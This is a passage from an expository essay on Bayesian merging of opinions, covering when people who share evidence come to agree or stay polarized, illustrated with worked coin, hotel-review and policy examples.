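The proof treats Ana's prior as the outcome of a lottery that picks Pᵃ with probability δ and Pˢ otherwise. If the lottery picks Pᵃ, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that forecasts based on Pᵃ merge with Ben's, and also with Ana's because her prior contains Pᵃ. Ana's and Ben's forecasts therefore merge with each other. If the lottery picks Pˢ, Ana's forecasts merge with those based on Pˢ, because her prior contains Pˢ too. But some event has probability one under Pˢ and zero under Q, and no evidence can change either number. The distance between forecasts based on Pˢ and Ben's therefore stays at 1, so Ana's distance from Ben must go to 1.

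So Ana can be certain of merging with Ben only if δ is 1, which gives another way to derive Kalai and Lehrer's 1994 result that absolute continuity is necessary.

Nielsen and Stewart stress that they have relaxed the original condition only slightly. Ana and Ben still agree about which finite records are possible and differ only over events that no finite amount of evidence can settle, yet this difference is enough to remove the guarantee of agreement. Nielsen and Stewart also do not think that rationality can demand absolute continuity, because it is a relation between two priors and someone would have to say whose prior sets the standard. Over infinite sequences, there is no prior with respect to which all the others are absolutely continuous.

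The word "polarization" can mislead, however, because a distance of 1 may come from a single event that is remote from anything the two people care about. In the example with means of c/√m, the distance stays at 1, but after 10,000 measurements their forecasts for the next hundred, taken together, differ by only 0.08.

### Settling for less

An obvious objection is that merging is too strict a requirement. Kalai and Lehrer defined a less strict version, called weak merging. For any fixed number k, however large, the distance between two people's forecasts for the next k observations must shrink to zero as the evidence accumulates, but their forecasts for the whole future may stay any distance apart. The people who disagree by c/√m merge in this weaker sense.

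Suppose Cara knows that a coin's probability of heads is exactly 0.65, while Ana starts with a smooth prior over that probability. As they watch the flips, Ana will come to agree with Cara about the next flip, and about the next thousand. But according to QuantEcon, the distance between their forecasts of the whole future never falls below 1, because Cara is certain that the share of heads will settle at exactly 0.65 and Ana always gives that value a probability of zero. Two people with smooth priors can therefore merge with each other while neither merges with Cara, though for most purposes it would be odd to say that they had failed to learn.

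*Compatible Measures and Merging* (Lehrer and Smorodinsky, 1996) weakens the requirement further. Under "almost weak merging", the two people's forecasts need to agree only about the near future, and they can still disagree at times, as long as those times become a negligible share of all the times they make forecasts. The paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for almost weak merging and describes many cases in which it occurs without absolute continuity. One sufficient condition is that the first person's prior is "diffused around" the second's, which is roughly how Ana's smooth prior relates to Cara's certainty.

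Many opinions that do not merge in the stronger sense still merge in these weaker senses. The two dogmatists' opinions do not, because they differ by 0.45 about every flip forever, and Miller and Sanchirico's result about random priors applies to weak merging too. Weak merging is also less useful to someone who has to plan for decades than to someone who can revise the plan after every few observations.

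Another reply is to accept the condition and argue that scientists tend to meet it. The philosopher John Earman suggested in 1992 that "decisions on zero priors help to define scientific communities". On this view, people who rule out the same things belong to one community, and we should expect evidence to produce agreement only within a community.

The result for pairs also holds for at least some groups of this kind. *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2018) describes a theorem by Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld. It assumes that every prior in the group is a weighted average of priors from the same finite set, and that the priors in that set agree about which events have probability zero. The largest distance between any two members' forecasts then almost surely goes to zero as evidence accumulates. Each member's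 updated forecasts remain weighted averages of the updated forecasts in the finite set, so no two members can be further apart than the most distant pair in that set.

Nielsen and Stewart reply that Earman's suggestion comes close to begging the question. If scientists count as one community only when they assign probability zero to the same propositions, communities agree on these by definition, and the theorem no longer explains why their members agree. Earman was sceptical about how much the merging theorems achieve. His suggestion also doesn't help when the dispute is between two communities, which may be when people most want to know whether evidence will settle it.

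In *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, Zaffora Blando (2022) looks for a clearer account of what the two people need to share. The argument concerns computable priors, for which a program can calculate the probability of any finite record to any desired precision. Roughly, a sequence is algorithmically random for Ana if it has every regularity that a program could specify and that she is certain the data will have. For example, if she is certain that a coin is fair, a sequence of tosses is random for her only if its share of heads approaches one half.

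The restriction to regularities that a program could specify is essential, because without it no sequence would be random. Someone who is certain that the coin is fair gives probability one to the flips differing somewhere from any given sequence. Differing from that sequence would therefore count as a rule, and the sequence itself would break it. There are only countably many programs, so the set of sequences that obey all the permitted rules still has probability one.

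Zaffora Blando proves that if every sequence that is random for Ana is also random for Ben, then Ana is certain that they will merge. This holds for nearly all the standard definitions of randomness. The exception is weak 1-randomness, which is too weak to require the share of heads to settle. Agreement about it does not guarantee merging, and Zaffora Blando leaves open whether it guarantees weak merging. If no sequence is random for both Ana and Ben, their priors are mutually singular.

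This result describes the condition without mentioning merging or events of probability zero, which partly answers Miller and Sanchirico. Ana and Ben may disagree about how likely each pattern is, but they need to expect the same kinds of long-run order in the evidence. The result does not make merging any easier to achieve. Its proof shows that agreement about randomness implies absolute continuity, and for several of the definitions such agreement is a strictly stronger requirement. Computability alone is not enough either, since the two dogmatists both have computable priors.

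## Does a guarantee with probability one say what will happen?

If Ana and Ben rule out exactly the same events, each is certain that their opinions will merge. But this certainty is itself one of their opinions, so someone who shares neither prior could still ask whether they will merge.

The philosopher Clark Glymour made this complaint in 1980 about the related theorem that a Bayesian will almost surely become certain of the truth. In a passage that Nielsen and Stewart quote, he objected that "it only tells us that rational Bayesians are certain that he will". Earman added in 1992 that "almost surely" can be used to sweep unpleasant facts under the rug. Both complaints apply to merging. There may be sequences of observations on which Ana and Ben never come to agree, and the merging theorem guarantees only that they both give the set of such sequences probability zero.

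### Two coins that the theorem leaves out

Suppose Ben, the sceptic, and Ana, the optimist, watch a coin whose bias is exactly 0.65. Because their priors are smooth, both give probability zero to the share of heads settling at that value, so the theorem does not establish whether they will merge when watching this coin, as QuantEcon points out. The same is true of any other particular coin, since every coin has some exact bias. The theorem does imply that Ana and Ben will merge for every bias outside some set to which they give probability zero, but it does not identify which biases belong to that set.

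At 0.65 they do merge, which follows from a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. It applies to models that have a fixed, finite number of unknown quantities and meet some smoothness conditions. If the true values lie inside the range the model allows, and a person's prior density is positive and continuous around them, that person's posterior is close to a normal curve after many observations. The curve's centre and width depend on the data, not the prior. For a coin, the centre is the share of heads so far and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true bias and n is the number of flips. Ana and Ben see the same flips, so their posteriors approach the same curve and therefore each other.

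The two posteriors come to agree because the gap between their centres shrinks faster than their width. If they only narrowed around 0.65, they could still barely overlap. After 600 flips the gap is 0.011, which is smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.019. After 60,000 flips the gap has shrunk to a hundredth of its earlier size, while the standard deviation has shrunk to a tenth.

If Ana and Ben flip a coin with two heads, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not apply, because a bias of 1 is at the edge of the possible range and Ben's prior density there is zero. After 1,000 heads they nearly agree about the next flip, with Ben giving heads a probability of 0.992 and Ana 0.999. But Ana gives a probability of 0.50 to the next 1,000 flips all being heads, and Ben gives it 0.004. After a million heads, these probabilities are almost unchanged for the next million flips. The distance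 between their forecasts of the whole future approaches 0.94 rather than 0.

So two people can meet the theorem's condition in both directions and still fail to merge on a sequence as simple as endless heads. This is consistent with the theorem, because both gave that sequence probability zero. But the theorem doesn't distinguish the coin with a bias of 0.65 from the coin with two heads, so another argument is needed to tell them apart.

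### Where the exceptions are harder to ignore

A theorem that Doob published in 1949 has the same kind of exception. Suppose the state is identified, meaning that the long-run frequencies of signals would reveal it. Doob proved that, for any prior, the posterior almost surely concentrates around the true state for every true state outside some set to which that prior gives probability zero. "Almost surely" refers to the probabilities of the data under the true state, so outside the exceptional set the result does not depend on anyone's opinion. But the exceptional set itself depends on the prior and can be huge. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) gives the example of someone who starts out certain that a coin's chance of heads is one third, and whose prior therefore leads to the truth only if that is the coin's actual bias.

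Such a person is dogmatic, and an open-minded prior can avoid this problem. A prior is open-minded if it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every state, however small. David Freedman proved in 1963 that such a prior is enough when each observation has finitely many possible values.

Giving positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth is not enough when the number of possible values is infinite, as when each observation is a count with no upper limit. The state is then an endless list of probabilities, one for each value. Freedman showed that for any true list and any false one, some prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true list and yet leads its holder, on data from the true list, to near-certainty of the false one. Ana and Ben could therefore both leave room for the truth, see the same unlimited data, and become nearly certain of different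 false lists.

This can happen because some lists near the true one match it well on common values but give rare values far too little probability. Each rare value observed sharply lowers the posterior probability of those lists. If most of the prior's weight near the truth is on such lists, a false list that fits the rare values better can end up with most of the posterior probability.

Freedman then showed in 1965 that most open-minded priors fail for most true lists, where "most" has a topological sense explained below. Some priors succeed for every list, but a prior can be open-minded without being one of them. According to Belot, statisticians have a rule of thumb that open-minded priors can be trusted when finitely many numbers are unknown but not when infinitely many are.

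In 1986 Freedman and Persi Diaconis published a more natural example than Freedman's earlier ones, which may look contrived. In it, someone estimates a quantity from repeated measurements whose errors have an unknown but symmetric distribution. For certain priors of a kind that statisticians commonly used, and certain true error distributions, the estimate swings between two wrong values forever.

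### May a Bayesian expect to fail?

Belot thinks the real problem is that Bayesians cannot admit that such failures could happen to them. Suppose Ana sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it will eventually settle into a repeating pattern. No finite record is enough to decide this. She gives probability one half to the digits being flips of a fair coin, and divides the other half among all the sequences that eventually repeat, so that each has a positive probability.

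An adversary who chooses the digits can keep changing Ana's mind. The adversary first shows digits from a repeating sequence. Each digit halves the weight of the fair-coin hypothesis and leaves the weight of that sequence unchanged, so even if the sequence's prior probability was only one in a million, Ana will think repetition more likely than not after 19 digits. The adversary then shows irregular digits until she favors the fair coin again, switches to another repeating sequence, and repeats this cycle forever.

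Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many sequences in this problem. For priors that never commit irrevocably to an answer on a finite record, failure is also "typical" in the topological sense, which can be defined by a game. Two players take turns adding a block of digits of any finite length to a sequence, and a set of sequences is typical if the second player can always force the result into it. The adversary's method shows that the second player can always force Ana to fail.

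Belot objects that Ana must give probability zero to the failures. He does not hold the failures themselves against Bayesians, since other methods of guessing fail in the same way. Ana can know that infinitely many sequences would defeat her, but she cannot think there is some chance of meeting one without violating Bayes' rule or the axioms of probability. Belot regards this as a compulsory form of arrogance. He also refuses to dismiss the failures as sceptical fantasies, because in this problem the digits eventually refute every false hypothesis about which sequence it is.

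Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that the topological notion of typicality is self-defeating. The second player could also add a long run of ones, then a much longer run of zeros, and so on, so in a typical sequence the share of ones never converges. Anyone who expected to see a typical sequence would have to be certain in advance that long-run frequencies do not exist, which is immodest. This is a good answer to the suggestion that Ana ought to expect failure. But Belot's proof that every prior fails on some sequence does not use typicality, and neither does the point that Ana must give her own failures probability zero.

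Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that most of the worry goes away if we consider learning from a large but finite number of observations. Ana can doubt that she will be close to the truth after a million digits, or any other finite number. She is certain only about the completed infinite sequence, which nobody will ever see.

Appealing to finite records works well for questions that a long record can nearly settle, such as the long-run share of heads, but less well for repetition, which no record comes close to settling. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger 2022) explicitly concedes that standard probability theory cannot adequately represent the idea that some hypotheses lie forever beyond finite inquiry, and it proposes a nonstandard framework instead. The appeal to finite records is also a problem for anyone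 who hoped to rely on merging, because the Blackwell–Dubins theorem is only about the limit.

Elga (2015) notes in *Bayesian humility* that the guarantee assumes countable additivity, and that Bayesians who reject this assumption are free to doubt that they will reach the truth. Suppose Ana gives a probability of one half to a coin landing heads forever and one half to a tail turning up eventually, but zero to the first tail coming on any particular flip. Countable additivity forbids this, because the zeros would have to add up to one half. If Ana rejects it, she is sure of heads on each flip, so she learns nothing from seeing heads, and her probability for endless heads stays at one half however many she sees. She knows this beforehand, so she does not expect to reach the truth.

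The same example shows that this modesty can prevent merging. Suppose Ben is certain of endless heads. Ana allows for everything he thinks possible, yet their probabilities for endless heads differ by one half forever. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, found that without countable additivity, Ana can fail to merge with someone whose prior is absolutely continuous with respect to hers exactly when her prior is a mixture of two different priors that agree about every finite record. Here, one of the two assigns probability one to endless heads. The other assigns probability one to a tail coming at some point, but probability zero to its coming on any particular flip. Elga's reply answers the charge of arrogance, but a Bayesian who adopts it can no longer rely on the merging theorem.

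### When everyone's model is wrong

So far the truth has been among the states that Ana and Ben consider. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out what happens when it is not. Under fairly general conditions, if the observations are independent draws from one distribution that none of a person's models matches, the posterior concentrates on the models closest to that distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true probability of each value x is p(x) and a model gives it q(x), the divergence is

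D = Σ p(x) × log(p(x)/q(x)).

This divergence is the average amount by which one observation raises the log of the likelihood ratio for the truth against the model. It is zero if the model is exactly right and positive otherwise. As observations accumulate, the likelihood ratio for the truth grows against every wrong model, but it grows most slowly against the one with the smallest divergence, so that model's odds against the other models grow without limit.

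Which model is closest depends on the models a person started with. Suppose Ana and Ben want to know whether a medical treatment works. Ana is sure that 70 per cent of patients recover if it works and 40 per cent if it does not. Ben is sure the figures are 80 and 50 per cent. In fact 60 per cent recover.

| Model | Predicted recovery rate | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: treatment works | 0.7 | 0.023 |
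| Ana: treatment does not work | 0.4 | 0.081 |
| Ben: treatment works | 0.8 | 0.105 |
| Ben: treatment does not work | 0.5 | 0.020 |

Ana will become certain that the treatment works, and Ben that it does not. If both start with even odds and 60 of the first 100 patients recover, Ana's odds are already about 350 to 1 that it works and Ben's about 4,700 to 1 that it doesn't. Any true recovery rate between about 55.3 and 66.1 per cent would lead them to these opposite conclusions. Their forecasts do not merge, because Ana goes on predicting that 70 per cent of patients will recover and Ben 50 per cent.

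In practice both would probably notice that their predictions were off and look for a better model. Bayes' rule can't supply one, because it only redistributes probability among hypotheses already on the list. The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a way for a Bayesian to add hypotheses during the inquiry. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that their proposal loses the usual guarantee of merging with the true hypothesis, even if someone thinks of that hypothesis and adds it. The paper offers a modified method that keeps a version of the guarantee.

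People also learn from what others do, and they may misread that too. In 2021 the economists Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser gave a criterion for where beliefs end up when people with different wrong models learn from each other's actions. Lasting disagreement is one possible outcome, and they set out conditions for it.

### A world that keeps changing

The economist Mordecai Kurz argued in 1994 that people can keep disagreeing even if their beliefs fit all the long-run frequencies in the data. If the world keeps changing, people can learn from a long record how often things happen on average, but not how likely they are this year. Kurz counted a belief as rational if it implies the same long-run frequencies as the data for every finite pattern of observations.

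Suppose a price rises in half of all years, and the rises and falls come in no discernible order. Ana thinks the chance of a rise is 0.7 in some years and 0.3 in the others, and that the two kinds of year are equally common and irregularly mixed. Ben thinks so too, but his sorting of the years is unrelated to hers. Both expect every pattern of rises and falls to be as common in the long run as it would be with a fair coin. So they meet Kurz's standard and agree about all the long-run frequencies, yet in about half of all years one of them puts the chance of a rise at 0.7 and the other at 0.3.

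### Betting on every forecast

In Vovk's game-theoretic version of merging, either two people's forecasts converge or at least one of the two people fails Sceptic's betting test. This holds on every sequence, including those to which Ana and Ben give probability zero, so the result doesn't need the qualifier "almost surely". Vovk imagines two people who agree about everything except two events. One person gives the first event a probability of one in a million and the second a probability of zero, and the other person does the reverse. Neither prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply, but the betting result does.

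With the two-headed coin, for instance, Ben is the one who fails. Someone who used Ana's forecasts to bet against Ben's would have multiplied their money by more than 10¹⁷ after 1,000 flips.

For forecasts of only the next observation, one result holds at every finite time, not just in the limit. Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, gives an exact formula for how fast the money can grow. It implies that Sceptic can bet so that the money held against one forecaster times the money held against the other is always at least e^S, where S is the sum of the squared distances between their forecasts so far. If neither amount has ever grown more than twentyfold, the product is at most 400, so the forecasts can have differed by 0.2 or more at most 149 times.

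This is a stricter test than Kurz's. Over a century, Ana's and Ben's forecasts of the price would differ by 0.4 in about 50 of the years, so S would be 8 and the product at least 2,980. Sceptic's money against at least one of them would therefore have grown at least 54-fold. Long-run frequencies cannot reveal the error because they average over all the years, whereas Sceptic bets on each year's forecast separately.

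In the medical example both forecasters fail. Once Ana has settled on 70 per cent and Ben on 50, another 100 patients with 60 recoveries would multiply the money of a gambler betting against Ana by about 9.5, and that of a gambler betting against Ben by about 7.5.

The bets require Ana and Ben to accept the same observations. Vovk notes that if neither ever treats a report as certain or changes a forecast, Sceptic wins nothing from either, however much they disagree. Sceptic's winnings would show only that Ana and Ben were both wrong about the recovery rate, not whether the treatment works.

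## Why can people who predict the same data disagree about what it shows?

In the example of the two mints, Ana and Ben kept disagreeing because no coin flip was relevant to their question. They can also keep disagreeing when the evidence is clearly relevant, if they are unsure how to interpret it.

### When the data reveals the state

Suppose Ana and Ben want to work out whether a hotel is good from an endless series of reviews, each positive or negative. Ana starts out 80 per cent sure that the hotel is good, and Ben only 20 per cent. Both know that good hotels get 60 per cent positive reviews and bad ones 40 per cent. A positive review therefore multiplies their odds that the hotel is good by 1.5, and a negative one divides them by 1.5. If 60 of the first 100 reviews are positive, their odds grow by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, which takes both Ana and Ben past 99 per cent.

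The hotel's quality is identified here because the long-run share of positive reviews will be 0.6 if the hotel is good and 0.4 if it is bad. Savage showed in 1954 that everyone almost surely becomes certain of the true state if people know how often each signal appears in each state, these frequencies differ between states, and nobody starts by giving the true state a probability of zero. Ana and Ben can therefore each be certain in advance that they will learn the truth (asymptotic learning) and that they will end up with the same probabilities for the state (asymptotic agreement).

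The demanding assumption is that they know the frequencies exactly. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, ask what such people would do if the share of positive reviews settled at a value they had ruled out. Suppose 700 of the first 1,000 reviews are positive. A hotel with a true rate of 60 per cent would do that well less than once in a billion times, but Ana and Ben have to attribute the result to luck. They become more certain than ever that the hotel is good, and still give the next review a 60 per cent chance of being positive.

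Most people would start to doubt their assumptions about reviews. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest the instruments were faulty or reacting to some other compound.

### When the frequencies are uncertain

So suppose that Ana and Ben don't know what share of positive reviews a good or a bad hotel gets. For each state, each of them spreads probability over all the shares from 0 to 1. Let f_good(ρ) be the density that a person gives to a long-run share of ρ if the hotel is good, and f_bad(ρ) the density if it is bad. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a lemma that, for two states, amounts to this:

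final odds that the hotel is good = prior odds × f_good(ρ) / f_bad(ρ),

where ρ is the share that they actually observe. The lemma assumes that the densities are continuous and positive everywhere.

We can derive this from the probability Ana gives to seeing k positive reviews out of n if the hotel is good. That probability is an average over all possible shares, weighted by her density. When n is large, only shares close to k/n had a real chance of producing the record, so the average is close to f_good(k/n) × 1/(n + 1). For a bad hotel, f_bad replaces f_good. When we divide one probability by the other, the factor 1/(n + 1) cancels, leaving only the ratio of the densities.

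A million reviews therefore amount to a single observation, the share. Further reviews let us estimate the share more precisely without adding evidence about what it means.

Suppose first that Ana and Ben both start at even odds but read reviews differently. Ana expects guests to be honest. She thinks that the long-run share of positive reviews has a 90 per cent chance of being above one half if the hotel is good, and a 10 per cent chance if it is bad. Ben suspects that bad hotels pay for praise, so he puts these chances at one third and two thirds. Within each half of the range, both regard all shares as equally likely. The share then settles at 0.7. The ratio of densities there is 9 for Ana and 1/2 for Ben, so she ends up 90 per cent sure that the hotel is good, and he ends up at 33 per cent. (These densities jump at one half, which the lemma does not strictly allow, but the jump makes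 no difference when the share settles at 0.7.)

| Reviews | Positive | Forecast for the next review (both) | Ana: hotel is good | Ben: hotel is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

They make identical forecasts of the next review at every step because, after averaging over the two states, both regard every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They initially agreed about the hotel too, but the reviews led them to disagree about it even though their forecasts of the reviews never differed. Someone betting on the reviews, as Vovk's Sceptic does, could not tell them apart.

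Now suppose Ana and Ben read reviews in the same way but have different priors. Both put the chance of a share of positive reviews above one half at 75 per cent for a good hotel and 25 per cent for a bad one, so both consider a share of 0.7 three times as likely if the hotel is good. If Ben starts at 0.2, a share of 0.7 moves his odds from 1/4 to 3/4, a probability of 0.43. If Ana starts at 0.8, her odds go from 4 to 12, a probability of 0.92. When they had these priors but knew the frequencies, both passed 99 per cent after 100 reviews. Here, their probabilities that the next review will be positive differ at the start, with Ana at 0.575 and Ben at 0.425, but after 100 reviews, 70 of them positive, both are at 0.70.

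More reviews would not help in either case. Ana and Ben can end up with exactly the same probability only if prior odds times density ratio happens to be the same for both. They can still end up close together if both have a large ratio. With a shared ratio of 1,000, for example, they would finish at 0.9998 and 0.996. However, Acemoglu and colleagues show that people who are nearly sure of the frequencies do not always end up nearly agreeing.

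### Why this does not contradict Blackwell and Dubins

Ana and Ben meet the condition of the merging theorem in both hotel examples, since neither rules out any set of review sequences that the other thinks possible. Their forecasts of all future reviews therefore merge, and in the first example the forecasts were identical from the start.

But the theorem covers only events defined by the sequence of observations. When Ana and Ben knew the frequencies, the hotel's quality was effectively such an event, because the hotel was good exactly when the share settled at 0.6 (apart from sequences with probability zero). Agreeing about all future reviews therefore meant agreeing about the hotel. Once every share is possible whether or not the hotel is good, no set of review sequences corresponds to the hotel being good. Even someone who had read every review that would ever appear would still need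 an opinion about whether a share of 0.7 indicated a good hotel.

Someone who only had to predict reviews could ignore this problem. But as Acemoglu and colleagues point out, an economist judging a policy wants to know what that policy will do, not how often other researchers will publish a given estimate for similar policies.

They give the example of two economists who read the same estimate, which shows that peer effects exist (the effects people have on those around them, such as classmates). The economist who already thought these effects were small is more likely to decide that the data or the method is unreliable, and so gives the estimate less weight. This can be bias, but it can also be correct updating, because a surprising result is evidence about the method as well as about peer effects. In the model, though, only doubts that a person already had can justify this. Ben had to suspect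 paid reviews before he read any, and could not add the suspicion afterwards to protect his opinion of the hotel.

### When shared evidence cannot push people apart

In a 1983 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Paget Gross told some subjects that a child came from a rich background and others that she came from a poor one. Both groups then watched the same film of her taking an oral test, in which she got some questions right and some wrong. Afterwards, the subjects who had been told she was rich rated her ability higher than before, and those who had been told she was poor rated it lower.

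Ana and Ben did something like this with the hotel, but only because they disagreed about how likely the reviews were in each state. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2011), in *Polarization and Ambiguity*, proved that Bayesians who agree about these likelihoods cannot polarize. Their theorem concerns a single question whose possible answers run in order from low to high, and it compares beliefs by stochastic dominance. Ana's beliefs stochastically dominate Ben's if, wherever we draw a line between low and high answers, she gives at least as much probability as he does to the answers above it. Polarization means that Ana starts out higher than Ben and the same signal moves her up and him down.

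The proof uses the fact that Bayes' rule raises a person's probability for an answer exactly when the signal was more likely under that answer than the person expected on average. If Ben moves down, his probability for the lowest answer cannot fall and his probability for the highest cannot rise, so the signal must be at least as likely under the lowest answer as under the highest. If Ana moves up, the reverse must hold. Both can be true only if the signal was equally likely under the two extreme answers and as likely as Ana and Ben each expected on average. Neither of them then changes their probability for either extreme. Repeating the argument for the next answer up, and so on, shows that no probability changes.

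Stochastic dominance is a strict standard, and people can move apart in weaker ways. Suppose the answer is 1, 2 or 3. Ben gives these probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and Ana gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. They learn that the answer is not 2. Ben's average falls from 1.7 to 1.4 and Ana's rises from 2.3 to 2.6, so they have polarized as measured by their averages. But Ben's probability for 3 has doubled to 0.2, so he has not moved down in the sense of the theorem.

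Baliga and colleagues explain polarization by giving up Bayes' rule. In their model, people dislike being uncertain about the probabilities themselves, which can lead two people to update in opposite directions. They add that disagreement about how likely a signal is in each state is probably a common, "if unsurprising", source of polarization.

### When it can push them apart on every question

Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, found that the result changes if people consider several linked questions. Two Bayesians who agree on how likely every signal is in every state can then move apart on all the questions at once, even by the strict standard, and stay apart forever.

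In the simplest example, Ben and Ana are unsure whether the best economic and immigration policies are liberal or conservative. Ben leans liberal on both, and Ana leans conservative on both. They then learn only that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative.

| Best policies | Ben before | Ben after | Ana before | Ana after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both liberal | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
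| Liberal on economics only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Liberal on immigration only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both conservative | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

The news raises Ben's probability that the liberal economic policy is best from 3/8 + 1/4 = 5/8 to 3/4, and lowers Ana's from 3/8 to 1/4. The same happens with immigration, so the gap between them doubles on both questions.

This is consistent with the theorem about a single question, because Ana and Ben disagree about how likely the news was given the answer to just one of the questions. If the liberal economic policy is best, Ben thinks there is a 3/5 chance that the answers match, since he expects the liberal immigration policy to be best too. If the conservative economic policy is best, he puts the chance at 1/3. His likelihood ratio for the news on the economic question is therefore 9/5, and the same calculation gives 5/9 for Ana. Their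 opinions about immigration affect how they read evidence about economics, much as their opinions about paid reviews affected how they read the evidence about the hotel.

The disagreement can last forever if each later signal is equally likely whether both answers are liberal or both are conservative.

Danenberg also proves limits on this, which the revised version of March 2026 sets out in full. With two answers to each of two questions, the news that the answers match is the only kind of evidence that can permanently drive people apart on both questions. Evidence that settles either question produces agreement on it, and evidence that rules out only one combination moves everyone the same way on each question. News that the answers differ can't drive people apart on both questions either. It would make each person's probabilities for "liberal" on the two questions add up to 1. Ben could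 then become more liberal on both only if his had added up to less than 1 beforehand, and Ana could become less liberal on both only if hers had added up to more than 1. But Ben started out more liberal than Ana on both questions, so his total was higher than hers.

If the two questions have more possible answers, other kinds of evidence can polarize people permanently, including evidence that makes matching answers less likely. For this to happen, the evidence must still leave the extreme answers to each question open. It also must not clearly favour answers that are high on both questions or low on both, or show that a high answer to one always goes with a low answer to the other.

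Polarization is also limited when we look at combinations of answers. In the example, Ben's probability that both conservative policies are best rises from 1/8 to 1/4, and Ana's rises from 3/8 to 3/4, so they move in the same direction. Danenberg proves that in the long run this is true of every complete set of answers, because unlimited evidence either rules a set out for both people or makes it more probable for both. A single signal can still push people apart on some combinations, but not permanently. If we define polarization by extending stochastic dominance in full to several questions at once, even one signal cannot polarize people.

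The size of the effect also depends on how surprising the news is. Ana and Ben each gave a probability of one half to the answers matching. If each had been 90 per cent sure of a match and had reached the same final probabilities as in the original case, the news would have widened the gap on each question by only 0.05, instead of 0.25. If they had learned that the answers did not match, both would have moved to one half on each question and agreed about everything.

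Danenberg suggests that something like this has happened in American politics. Since the 1970s, politicians and other elites have moved further apart, and a person's position on one issue has become a better guide to their positions on others. Learning that mixed positions did not make sense could have been enough to polarize people. The model shows that this is possible for Bayesians, but Danenberg does not test whether it happened or explain where the evidence that the issues were linked would have come from.

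### An experiment with urns

Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, tested a related idea in the laboratory. Their example is two voters learning about a challenger for office. The voters may come to agree completely about the challenger's quality, but if one thinks well of the incumbent and the other does not, they will disagree more and more confidently about which candidate is better.

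The experimenters ran eight sessions with six students each. Each session had three rounds of betting, called sets, and for each set the experimenters picked one of four urns at random. Every urn had two compartments with four balls each. One compartment held red and green balls, three of one colour and one of the other. The other held white and black balls, split the same way. Group 1 was the urn with mostly green and mostly white balls and the urn with mostly red and mostly black balls. The other two urns made up Group 2. The students bet on which group the urn came from, so they needed to know about both compartments.

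Each student first privately saw one ball from the red and green compartment. Everyone then saw 14 more draws together. In half the sets, which Andreoni and Mylovanov call "separate", all 14 came from the white and black compartment. In the "joint" sets, they came from both. After every draw, the students could place up to nine bets on each group. A winning bet paid 10 points, and the nth bet on a group cost n points, so a student who thought Group 1 had a probability of 0.35 did best by placing three bets on it and six on Group 2.

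A Bayesian student who has seen only the private ball has no reason to prefer either group. But if the first public ball is white, a student who saw a green ball should put the probability of Group 1 at 0.625, and one who saw a red ball should put it at 0.375. As further draws show that most of the balls are white, these probabilities approach 0.75 and 0.25. The students disagree more about the group because they increasingly agree about the white and black compartment. Draws from both compartments would eventually lead them to agree about the group.

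The students behaved roughly as this predicts. Disagreement between those who had seen different private balls became more frequent over the separate sets and less frequent over the joint ones. The main exception was that about 20 per cent of students clearly favoured one group after seeing only their private ball.

These students differed in their private information, whereas Ana and Ben differ in their priors. Andreoni and Mylovanov could therefore test whether the disagreement would end once the students could learn what the others had seen. After the last draw, they showed everyone the total that all six students had bet on each group so far, and let them bet once more. If the students were all good Bayesians and all knew it, the totals should have removed any disagreement, as in Aumann's theorem.

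Some disagreement remained in 9 of the 24 sets. The group with more bets was the right one in 21 sets, but the students gave the bet totals too little weight. In a regression of their final bets, their own earlier bets had a coefficient of 0.039, against 0.015 for everyone else's. Much of this gap came from students who had favoured a group based on one private ball. They gave their own earlier bets more than ten times as much weight as other people's. Among students who had bet correctly at the start, the coefficients were 0.028 for their own bets and 0.019 for other people's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

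## How can a tiny doubt about the signals prevent agreement?

Ana and Ben had serious doubts about how guests write hotel reviews, so it isn't surprising that they went on disagreeing about the hotel. A tiny doubt can also prevent agreement, which is more surprising. Two people who are completely sure how often good and bad hotels get positive reviews end up agreeing, and one would expect people who are 99.9 per cent sure to behave almost exactly like them.

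Most economic models assume that everyone starts with the same prior, and economists usually defend this assumption by arguing that long experience of the same events would have removed any differences. Acemoglu and colleagues tested this defence by letting people's doubts about the signals shrink towards zero. They found that each person becomes sure of learning the truth, but that two people can both remain almost sure that they will never agree.

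### Two people who are 99 per cent sure

Suppose Ben initially gives the hotel a one in three chance of being good, and Ana gives it two in three. Ben is 99 per cent sure that a good hotel gets 76 per cent positive reviews and a bad one 76 per cent negative, give or take half a percentage point. He gives the remaining 1 per cent to the possibility that reviews are worthless, in which case every long-run share of positive reviews is equally likely, whether the hotel is good or bad. Ana's view of the reviews is the same, except that she replaces 76 per cent with 74.

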